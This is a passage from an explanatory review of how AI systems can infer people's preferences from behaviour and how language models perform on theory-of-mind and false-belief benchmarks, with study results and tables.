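Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the answer is no. They separate a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes her reasoning along with all her biases and mistakes. They then give the observer an enormous advantage by supposing that it already knows what she would do in every possible situation. The argument goes as follows:

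1. Her behaviour is the joint product of her reward and her planner, and the observer can see neither.
2. For any reward whatever, there is a planner that would turn it into exactly her behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and simply does what she does. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. The observer might respond by preferring the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce. But every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and some absurd pairs contain hardly anything else. They are among the simplest pairs available.
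4. Reversing both the real reward and the real planner leaves her behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. The reversed pair is about as simple as the real one.
5. The pair that people would recognise as reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates.

Favouring simple explanations therefore doesn't identify the right pair, and it ranks some plainly wrong pairs highly. Armstrong and Mindermann call three of these degenerate. The table shows what those three pairs and the reversed pair from premise 4 would mean for the traveller.

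| Pair | Reward | Planner | The traveller on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Does what she does, whatever the reward | She wants nothing and took the train for no reason |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wanted exactly this and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She wanted anything but this and always chooses the worst |
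| Reversed | The opposite of her real reward | The opposite of her real planner | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and her planning defeats her |

An agent would make different bookings for her depending on which pair it accepted. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to prefer one booking to another. With the greedy pair, it would copy her choices, including her mistake of booking the wrong date. With the anti-greedy pair, it would book anything except what she would have chosen.

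Premise 5 is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, and support it by pointing out how much detail an account of human bias needs. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple theory for inferring people's wants from their behaviour.

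The measure of simplicity is open to question too, since someone could invent a programming language in which the right pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, which has no settled definition.

But even without premise 5, the reversed pair would remain, so an observer relying only on simplicity still couldn't tell whether the traveller loves or hates flying.

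### Ruling out the wrong pairs

The most direct reply is to assume that people are roughly rational. If the traveller tends to choose what is better for her, the observer can discard the indifferent, anti-greedy and reversed pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that some such assumption, which they call normative, is necessary. They argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

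Assuming that the person is roughly rational does not rule out the greedy pair so easily. Rawat and Rust describe a similar case where the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Under the softmax rule, this reward fits her behaviour perfectly, whatever she really wants. But it may predict her behaviour wrongly when her circumstances change, for example if the train becomes slower.

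Economists avoid this by restricting the rewards as well. For example, they might assume they know the value of one option, such as doing nothing, in every situation. If they get that value wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly but make wrong predictions.

Assuming too much rationality also causes errors. People make some mistakes again and again, and an observer who expects only random slips will take a repeated mistake for a preference. For example, a user who always books late and pays more doesn't necessarily want to pay more. Some researchers have tried to infer particular biases, such as a tendency to plan only a short way ahead, along with the person's preferences. This is sensible, but it works only for biases the researchers have thought to include.

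Another reply is to collect richer evidence. More observations of the same kind can't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because their observer already knows everything the person would do. But if the observer assumes the person is roughly rational, more observations can help a lot. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by seeing her act in two environments that work differently enough. An agent could similarly compare the user's choices on several routes, with the flight clearly on screen each time.

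If the observer already knows what someone wants, it can work out her beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. The researchers could then infer from where the players served how they thought each direction affected their chances.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he will win. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could see whether she was judging her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour could tell which motive she had, but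 only if they knew what each part of her thinking represented.

Another way to learn what a user wants is to listen to what she says. Formally, this changes less than it might seem, because saying "I hate flying" is also behaviour. A planner that made her act against her wants could also make her say the opposite of what she wants, so her remark is evidence only if people usually mean what they say. That assumption is much safer than most of the others, which is why one sentence from a user can outweigh a year of her bookings.

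Armstrong and Mindermann have a reason not to rely entirely on people's own accounts. What people say about their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. This is a serious problem when an agent has to work out what someone values in life, but it matters much less when the agent has to work out whether she minds flying.

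### Inverse planning with a language model

A language model may already have many of the assumptions that an observer needs. Its training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, and it can reproduce their judgements without deriving them from anything. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combined this knowledge with an explicit use of Bayes' rule:

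1. The language model lists possible preferences and gives each one a prior.
2. For each preference, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action, given what she can see.
3. The person acts.
4. Ordinary code uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next action.

The main task is adapted from the food-truck study. A person walks through a series of rooms and can eat at a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. The restaurants are almost always open, but she can't be sure that one is open until she reaches a room where she can see it. In one pair of cases, she goes far enough to see the Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, she probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it was open, her walk isn't consistent with any strong preference.

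GPT-4o chose among 20 possible preferences, so an even spread would give each 5%. The full method gave the right preference 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. Without the method, GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when the restaurant was closed and 1.9% when it was open, so its answer hardly changed with the one fact that mattered. Two other prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, increased confidence that the person preferred Chinese food, based on what she ended up eating and not on where she had first tried to go.

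In a second study, Gelpí and colleagues compared six configurations on ten different walks. One was an optimal Bayesian model that used no language model. It assumed that the person thinks each restaurant is 95% likely to be open and heads for her favourite by the shortest route, with a 1% chance of moving at random. The other five used a language model in different ways:

- **Full method:** the language model estimates the likelihoods and code calculates the posterior.
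- **Own posterior:** the language model also calculates the posterior.
- **One prompt:** the language model carries out all the steps in a single answer.
- **Step by step:** the prompt only tells the language model to think step by step.
- **Direct:** the language model simply gives its probabilities.

The table shows how closely the results of four of the seven language models correlated with those of the optimal model, where 1 is perfect agreement.

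| Language model | Full method | Own posterior | One prompt | Step by step | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |

The weaker models were worst at calculating the posterior. When they had to do this themselves instead of leaving it to code, GPT-3.5 fell from 0.62 to −0.02 and Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.68 to −0.06. The five weaker models' likelihoods were probably also poor, since they reached only 0.55 to 0.74 even when code did the calculation.

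GPT-4o could calculate the posterior, but it didn't combine the steps into inverse planning unless the prompt set them out. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models can easily do this arithmetic, but the study can't show whether they would also take the right steps without being told to.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested a case much closer to an assistant's work. Carol has to book a restaurant for a surprise party and doesn't know what her colleague Alice likes. She sees Alice choose food on four occasions, but on three of them something other than taste limits the choice, such as Alice being ill or the two of them being in a small town with only fast food and doughnuts. Alice picks Thai food on the remaining occasion.

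The full method assigned 37% probability to Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences, while the direct approach assigned them under 5%. The direct approach assigned 62% to her liking comfort food, wanting something cheap or preferring simple home cooking. It treated what she had settled for as evidence of what she liked. This was a single invented case in which another language model played Alice, so it illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is.

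Explicit inverse planning helped less when someone acted on a false belief. Gelpí and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MMToM-QA, a benchmark with 300 scenarios in which a person searches an apartment and the model has to infer what she is looking for. Inverse planning raised the model's overall accuracy from 34% to 67.5%, compared with 74% for people. But when the person had a false belief, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%, while people scored 76.7%.

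## False-belief tests given to language models, and what altered versions show

GPT-4 did badly in the apartment scenarios when the person searching had a false belief, although it had become well known in 2023 for passing false-belief tests. Much of the dispute over those results concerns what happens when someone changes a small detail of the story.

### The first passes

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posted *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, a paper in which he gave versions of the classic false-belief stories to several models. According to Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski concluded that the models could do about as well as nine-year-olds.

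The version that Kosinski published in a journal in 2024 is much stricter. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight stories:

- In one story, a character has a false belief about what is in a container or where an object is.
- In three control stories, the character's belief is true. For example, somebody has told her what is inside, or the container is open.
- The other four stories reverse the first four, for instance by swapping the contents and the label, so that the correct answers swap too.

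A model counted as solving a task only if it got all eight stories right. Someone guessing between two options would do this less than once in 250 tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Two GPT-3.5 models each solved 20%, including the one previously compared with nine-year-olds, and older models solved none.

The models' results are only roughly comparable with children's. The test was harder for the models in one way, because the children in those studies didn't have to answer eight versions of a story correctly to get credit for it. It was easier in another, because the children hadn't read a large part of what psychologists have written about the test.

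James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave five kinds of test to GPT and Llama 2 models and compared the models' results with those of 1,907 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", in which characters lie, joke or bluff. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the results for GPT-4, which matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

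GPT-4 did poorly on faux pas tests, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Suppose a guest calls a vase hideous, and the host turns out to have made it. The model has to say whether the guest knew who made the vase. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't give enough information. It did well when Strachan and colleagues asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, so it had apparently made the inference but answered too cautiously.

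Llama 2 scored higher than people on the original faux pas question because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know what made the remark offensive, which was the correct answer on that test. It also tended to give this answer when the story suggested that the speaker did know.

In another early comparison, Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023) gave the same items to 11 models, 37 children aged seven and eight, and 36 aged nine and ten. The items were newly written and departed from the standard ones to varying degrees. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) report in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that most of the models did worse than the children on some of the tasks.

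### A bag you can see through

Ullman started with a misleading-container story much like the Smarties test. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, so she believes the label when she reads it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she thinks the bag contains chocolate.

Ullman then made the bag transparent and left the rest of the story almost unchanged. The right answer changes for a simple reason:

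1. Anyone looking at the bag can see the popcorn.
2. Sam is looking at the bag, because she reads its label.
3. She therefore sees the popcorn.
4. The label contradicts what she sees, and people normally trust their eyes over a label, so she believes that the bag contains popcorn.

GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam couldn't read the label, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In stories like Sally–Anne, changing "in" to "on" can change the correct answer. If Anne moves the marble from the top of the basket to the top of a box, Sally will see it when she comes back.

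Ullman argued that researchers should assume a model lacks theory of mind until they have strong evidence otherwise, and that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. This is persuasive for GPT-3.5, because anyone tracking what Sam could see would hardly need the label. It seems too strong as a general rule, since competent people also get some easy questions wrong. Kosinski's open-container control is also quite similar to the transparent bag, and GPT-4 must have handled it in the container tasks it solved.

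### Answers that need no mentalising

A model that passes the original story but fails the altered one may have been using a shortcut. Critics have mostly suspected contamination, word association and story templates.

*ToMBench* pointed out that the classic stories, or close copies of them, are probably in models' training data, a problem called contamination. Ullman's altered versions have been online since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones. Some of the models they tested identified a story as a classic false-belief test. A psychologist would also recognise it, so this doesn't show that the model was repeating a remembered answer.

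Most developers don't publish their training data, which makes contamination hard to rule out. OLMo's developers do, and for *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and confirmed that their test stories weren't in it.

A model can answer correctly by word association even on a story it has never seen. It may have learned that when somebody "reads the label", the word on the label usually comes next. It would then say "chocolate" whether or not Sam could see the popcorn.

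A model could answer a false-belief question correctly by learning a template, or familiar plot, without representing what anyone believes. In nearly every published story with the Sally–Anne plot, for example, the right answer is the object's original place. New names and objects don't remove this shortcut. The control in which Sally watches the move reveals it, because the right answer is then the new place.

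In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) examined six tasks and found that models had some of the relevant abilities but struggled with examples designed so that shallow rules would fail. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. They warned against drawing conclusions from a few anecdotes, a narrow set of benchmarks, or tests that psychologists designed for people.

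Melanie Sclar and colleagues automated the search for such examples with a program called ExploreToM. It builds stories from simple events, such as a character entering a room, leaving it, moving an object or telling someone something. The program tracks who witnessed each event, so it can work out what every character believes and therefore the right answers. A search algorithm then looks for combinations of events that are hard for a particular model. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on the resulting stories and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0%.

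The program selected these stories for being difficult, so the scores don't estimate how the models do on ordinary stories. They still indicate a weakness in the models, because the difficulty came from ordinary comings and goings rather than a trick like the transparent bag.

### The word "thinks"

Another approach is to balance the stories so that no simple rule gets a good score. Two studies from 2026 used the same 192 passages, which come from earlier work by Sean Trott and colleagues. There are 12 scenarios, in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each scenario has 16 versions, which differ in four respects:

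- whether the first character sees the move;
- whether the last sentence says what the character thinks ("John thinks the book is in the …") or what he does ("John goes to get the book from the …");
- which place the passage mentions first;
- which place it mentions last.

Every passage mentions both places twice. A model that always chose the original place, or whichever place the passage mentioned last, would be right half the time. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each place as the next word, rather than asking the models a question.

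Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The predictions of 14 models reliably changed depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, and the average was 56.4%. The 613 people, who each completed one passage, were right about 82.7% of the time. Larger models tended to do better, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size.

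Trott and colleagues also tested how much of human performance could be learned from the statistics of language alone. If those statistics were enough, a model's word probabilities should predict people's answers so well that knowing what the character had seen would add nothing. For all 41 models, knowing this still improved the predictions a lot. Statistical patterns in text therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of what people do on this task. That conclusion holds only for the models tested, which didn't include the leading commercial ones, and better models might explain the rest.

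People and models were both more likely to choose the original place when the sentence said "thinks", and the effect was about equally strong in both. A plausible reason is that, in ordinary speech, someone who says "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" often doubts that Bo went. If she were sure, she would probably say "Alex knows".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same passages to 17 models and found that this one word could make a model look very good or very bad. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of OLMo 2 after their initial training, before they learned to follow instructions.

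| Size (parameters) | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief passages right when they contained "thinks", but only 19% of the matched passages in which the character had watched the move. It chose the original place almost regardless of what the character had seen. It could have scored at most 19% if it had needed to get both passages in a pair right.

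The passages weren't in OLMo 2's training data, so the model can't have been repeating memorised answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that it had learned both the typical plot and the typical use of "thinks". They also isolated the difference that "thinks" made to processing inside the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding that difference to the model's processing raised accuracy on false-belief passages without the word and lowered it on true-belief passages.

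Training models to follow instructions reduced the effect somewhat, while training them to reason at length increased it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unable to reason about beliefs. The word may interfere with an ability the models have. Either way, a test that contains only false beliefs will overestimate these models, so Kosinski was right to insist on the controls.

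### Altered stories and written-out reasoning

Ullman had only a handful of examples. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) expanded the idea into a dataset of 1,088 questions based on seven scenarios. They altered each scenario in up to ten ways, five of them from Ullman.

One of the new alterations depends on what somebody likes. Esther finds a gift box from her parents and can tell by shaking it that it contains small sweets. The card says her parents are sure she will like them. She has told them that she likes no sweets except chocolate truffles, not even liquorice. She should therefore expect truffles, although the box contains liquorice. A model has to consider what her parents know about her tastes and what she would conclude from the card.

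Nickel and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. They either asked for just the answer or had the model first write down what the character believed after each sentence. The table gives average accuracy for some of the alterations. They treat 50% as chance.

| Version of the story | Answer only | With written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
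| Information comes from a known trickster | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Label the character can't interpret | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Esther's gift and similar stories | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Writing out their reasoning helped the models a lot with the original stories and the trickster alteration, but they did worse on several other alterations. Nickel and colleagues suggest that an early detail, such as the character's inability to read, loses its influence as the model writes more steps. The models' answers were usually correct when their steps were and incorrect otherwise, though the relationship was far from perfect.

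Models that scored well below 50% were probably giving the answer to the unaltered story, since a model answering at random would be right about half the time. Llama 3 70B got every unaltered story right under both prompts, but only 42.9% of the transparent-container stories without written reasoning and 57.1% with it. The samples are small, and many of the percentages are multiples of one fourteenth, so a single answer can move a model's score by about seven points.

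De Haan and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. These are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The models solved nearly all the standard Sally–Anne items and most of the 14 new stories that de Haan and colleagues wrote on Ullman's principles. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 stories with its reasoning switched on, but lost marks on six of those ten with it switched off.

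All the models had trouble with the remaining four stories. Two had transparent containers in a Sally–Anne plot, and two had objects lying on top of furniture. GPT-5 got half marks on the first two, and no model got any marks on the furniture stories. The models handled a transparent bag with a misleading label, but not a transparent container when someone had moved the object in it. The familiar plot seems to have influenced their answers, though four stories are too few to be sure.

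### When an error is a misreading

In one of the stories the models failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude wrote that Adu didn't know about the move, called the story a classic false-belief task, and concluded that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues expected the answer to be the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view and Adu will see it when he walks in. They think the models fail because the difference from the classic task is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

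Claude's answer isn't absurd, since Adu might well glance at the chest first, and if he sees the flower at once, he doesn't have to look for it. But Claude's explanation never mentions that the flower was visible, so nothing in it suggests that Claude was relying on this reading.

DeepSeek R1 made a more revealing mistake on another story. A friend tells Jake, a shoe enthusiast, that a shoe box contains children's toys, and Jake believes him. Jake then finds the box and reads its label, "nike shoes". R1 had to judge whether the statement that Jake was delighted to find the box was true or false. It reasoned that Jake believed the box held toys and so had no reason to be delighted. But it then mistook the statement for part of the story and concluded that he must be delighted. This misreading lowered its score even though it had inferred Jake's belief correctly.

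Models can also fail these tests because they lose track of events in the story. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a system that translates a story into a formal planning language, so that software can keep track of where everything is. This raised benchmark scores substantially. If a model gets an item right once software tracks the events, its earlier mistake probably wasn't about beliefs. The paper recommends that benchmark designers use this as a check, because errors that remain are better evidence of a problem with beliefs.

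Many adults make mistakes on these tests too, so a single mistake doesn't show that someone lacks theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues point out that adults in the study by Strachan and colleagues sometimes failed altered versions of the stories. The adults who read Trott's passages got about one in six wrong, even though those were ordinary stories about moved objects.

Adults also make mistakes when distracted, so one failure by a model shouldn't be given too much weight. But distracted adults make mistakes in all kinds of stories, so the comparison doesn't excuse results like those for OLMo 2, which was almost always wrong in one kind of story and almost always right in its mirror image. For other alterations, nobody knows how unusual the models' errors are, because Nickel and colleagues didn't give their altered stories to people. They acknowledge that a proper comparison needs human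 results.

### People who leave the conversation

A short story spells out who went out and what they missed, but people in a real conversation have to notice this for themselves. *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 256 conversations in which characters come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey then comes back, and the conversation moves on.

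The model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question about the same piece of information:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (She doesn't know.)
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed?
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever?
- Does David know this? Does Sally?

All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda said it, so someone who has understood the conversation should be able to answer them all. Kim and colleagues therefore also report how often a model correctly answers every question about a piece of information. They call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model answers some correctly but misses others that need the same reasoning. The test's wrong answers also share many words with the conversation, which makes word association less useful.

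In 2023, GPT-4 had the best score of any model on this stricter measure, 12.3%, while graduate students in computer science scored 87.5%. An independent tester repeated the test in 2026 with a sample of 174 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the independent tester used a language model to grade the answers and Kim and colleagues had used simpler automatic methods. But the change in grading alone is very unlikely to explain such a large increase.

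The students answered only 32 sets and got 28 right, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain, though the models probably still trailed people at the time of testing. The models did much better at choosing between two statements of a person's belief than at listing everyone who knew something. People did about equally well on both.

Some of the remaining errors are clearly failures to track who knows what. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as if he had heard the story. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite error, leaving people off its lists of who knew something unless the conversation explicitly confirmed that they did.

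Other errors come from flaws in the benchmark. In one conversation, Elena hears Collin describe a family tradition and leaves. Nina arrives, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know the tradition. A model gave an answer that is at least as good, saying that Collin believes she does know it because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

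Conversations can also test whether a model recalls what somebody used to believe. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, use the example of Alex, who wants to book a restaurant for an anniversary and assumes he can book on the same day. Partway through, he learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Six older models were good at identifying what a person like Alex believed by the end, but much worse at identifying what he had believed before. An assistant would need the earlier belief to understand why he hadn't booked sooner. But language models wrote these conversations and checked the questions, so some items may be flawed too.

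### Beyond false beliefs

*CogToM* (2026), the largest of the recent benchmarks, covers much more than false beliefs. Tong, Yue and colleagues adapted 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology, into 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, asking each question five times with the options in different orders. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, scored over 80%. On most questions of the kinds earlier benchmarks used, the models averaged 90% to 100% correct, so those questions can no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

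The scores on newer kinds of task were much more uneven. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which children master earlier and which involves judging whether someone knows something from what they could perceive. CogToM also has a version of the crackers-and-broccoli test that Repacholi and Gopnik gave to toddlers. The 22 models averaged about 60% on it, compared with about 95% on questions about people who have several desires. This weakness is surprising because understanding that someone else may like what you dislike is basic to inferring a preference. However, the average includes some very weak models, such as Llama 2 7B, which scored below 20%.

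Tong and colleagues think that learning from text makes sophisticated social reasoning easy for models and simple perception hard, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The median score on questions about what others perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models that score below chance may be consistently interpreting questions differently than their writers intended. One task about spatial viewpoints also repeats five puzzles with different nouns, so a model that misreads one puzzle will get many items wrong.

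The human comparison in CogToM is also unusual. Tong and colleagues report how often two trained annotators chose the same answer, and the two always agreed on the perception questions. This shows that the questions had clear answers for trained people, but not how well ordinary people would do. GPT-5.1 generated many of the scenes, under human supervision, which might have given it an advantage.

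*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) examined more than models' final answers. It had models write out the facts of 895 stories from *ToMBench* and what every character believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a Sally–Anne story, for example, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket without Bob knowing. A model might correctly record that Bob thinks the ball is still in the box, but wrongly record that Bob thinks Alice believes it is in the basket. Bob can't think that, because he doesn't know she moved it.

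Bawatneh and colleagues scored each list by combining the share of its entries that were correct with the share of the reference entries it included. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which of those facts each character knew.

The score of 61.6 should be treated with caution because a language model also produced the reference lists. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 72.9 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared its lists with human ones for 21 stories. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether entries matched. When Llama 3.3 70B judged them instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

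The comparison with ordinary questions depends less on the exact score. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering multiple-choice questions about the same stories, with 54% right. Bawatneh and colleagues also found individual cases of the opposite, in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but had recorded that a character knew about an event that happened while she was away.

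## Does a pass show a model of other minds?

Bawatneh and colleagues found models that answered every question about a story correctly, yet recorded that an absent character knew what had happened while she was away. Those models may have worked out what each character believed and made a mistake when writing it down, or they may have reached the right answers without working out anybody's beliefs.

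### Theory of mind as a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, try to settle this for one model by checking whether its answers fit together. They argue as follows:

1. Theory of mind is a theory, meaning a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. People use it forwards to predict what someone will do, and backwards to infer what someone believes or wants.
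2. Answers that come from such a model are coherent, abstract and consistent. Coherent answers combine beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way. Abstract answers follow the same principles whether the story is about fruit or films. Consistent answers fit together in both directions, so if a model infers a desire from an action, that desire should also lead it to predict the action.
3. GPT-4o's answers are fairly coherent, but they are neither abstract nor consistent.
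4. GPT-4o's answers therefore don't come from a causal model of minds.

A model could meet this standard without reasoning about people as humans do. For example, a model might predict that everyone walks towards the fruit they dislike. If a man walks to the apples, the model should then infer that he dislikes apples. It would be wrong about nearly everybody, but its predictions and inferences would be consistent with each other. A benchmark that takes human answers as ground truth would only give this model a low score, so Muchovej and colleagues consider their approach more charitable.

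### Fruit and films

For their first experiment, Muchovej and colleagues invented a small world called ContainerWorld. Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one.

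Nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of tastes and nine arrangements of the real contents make 243 combinations. The researchers described each combination to GPT-4o, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the model's probabilities for "box" and "basket" as the next word.

The researchers compared the answers with those of HumanToM, a set of rules. Under these rules, Jason uses the nearby box unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes. If he likes only apples and thinks the box is full of oranges, he will cross the room to get apples from the basket, even if the box really contains apples too. The researchers also tried simpler rules that ignore his beliefs, his desires or the effort of walking.

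In MovieWorld, Alex is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours and is an action film, a romance or both. The wait replaces the walk and the genres replace the fruit, so every case in one world has an exact counterpart in the other. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with four of the sets of rules, as reported in a conference draft of *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*.

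| What the rules take into account | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs (HumanToM) | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and costs | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Costs only | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's 87.2% is only slightly higher than the score a model would get by always answering "box", since HumanToM itself picks the box about 85% of the time. But the percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 cases where HumanToM does, and in 29 others. That is decent evidence that it took Jason's beliefs and tastes into account.

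In MovieWorld, by the same arithmetic, GPT-4o sent Alex to the later film in all 36 cases where the rules call for it, but also in 97 where they don't. Muchovej and colleagues think the change from effort to waiting time probably explains the drop in agreement.

A model with an abstract theory should give matching answers in matching cases, even if those answers differ from HumanToM's. To check this, Muchovej and colleagues correlated GPT-4o's answers in the two worlds. They also asked it to work backwards from the character's actions to his mind. In 162 desire questions per world, they told it what the character believed, what was really there and what he did, and asked what he liked. Another 54 questions gave his desires and asked for his beliefs, and 18 asked for both.

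| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His desires | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Only inferences about beliefs carried over well. Inferences about desires carried over worst, which is a problem for preference inference because an agent has to make the same kind of inference to work out an unspoken preference from a user's actions.

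The difference may have arisen because the belief questions stated the real contents of the containers or the real genres of the films. GPT-4o could have given similar answers in both worlds by assuming that the character believed the truth, whereas the desire questions offered no such default.

### Checking predictions against inferences

Even if GPT-4o had separate theories about fruit and films, its predictions and inferences should have agreed within each world. Muchovej and colleagues checked for this agreement in two ways.

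In the stricter check, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions of what people with various desires would do, to calculate what it should infer from people's actions. They then compared this with what it did infer. In ContainerWorld, the calculated and actual inferences weren't positively correlated. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, reports correlations for MovieWorld of 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for the two together.

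The looser check didn't assume that GPT-4o follows Bayes' rule. If GPT-4o inferred from Jason's walk to the basket that he liked only apples, the researchers looked up what it had predicted for a Jason who liked only apples. The inference passed if the prediction was the basket. Each action appeared in half of the questions, so random inferences would pass about half the time. The conference draft gives these pass rates:

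| Inference | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

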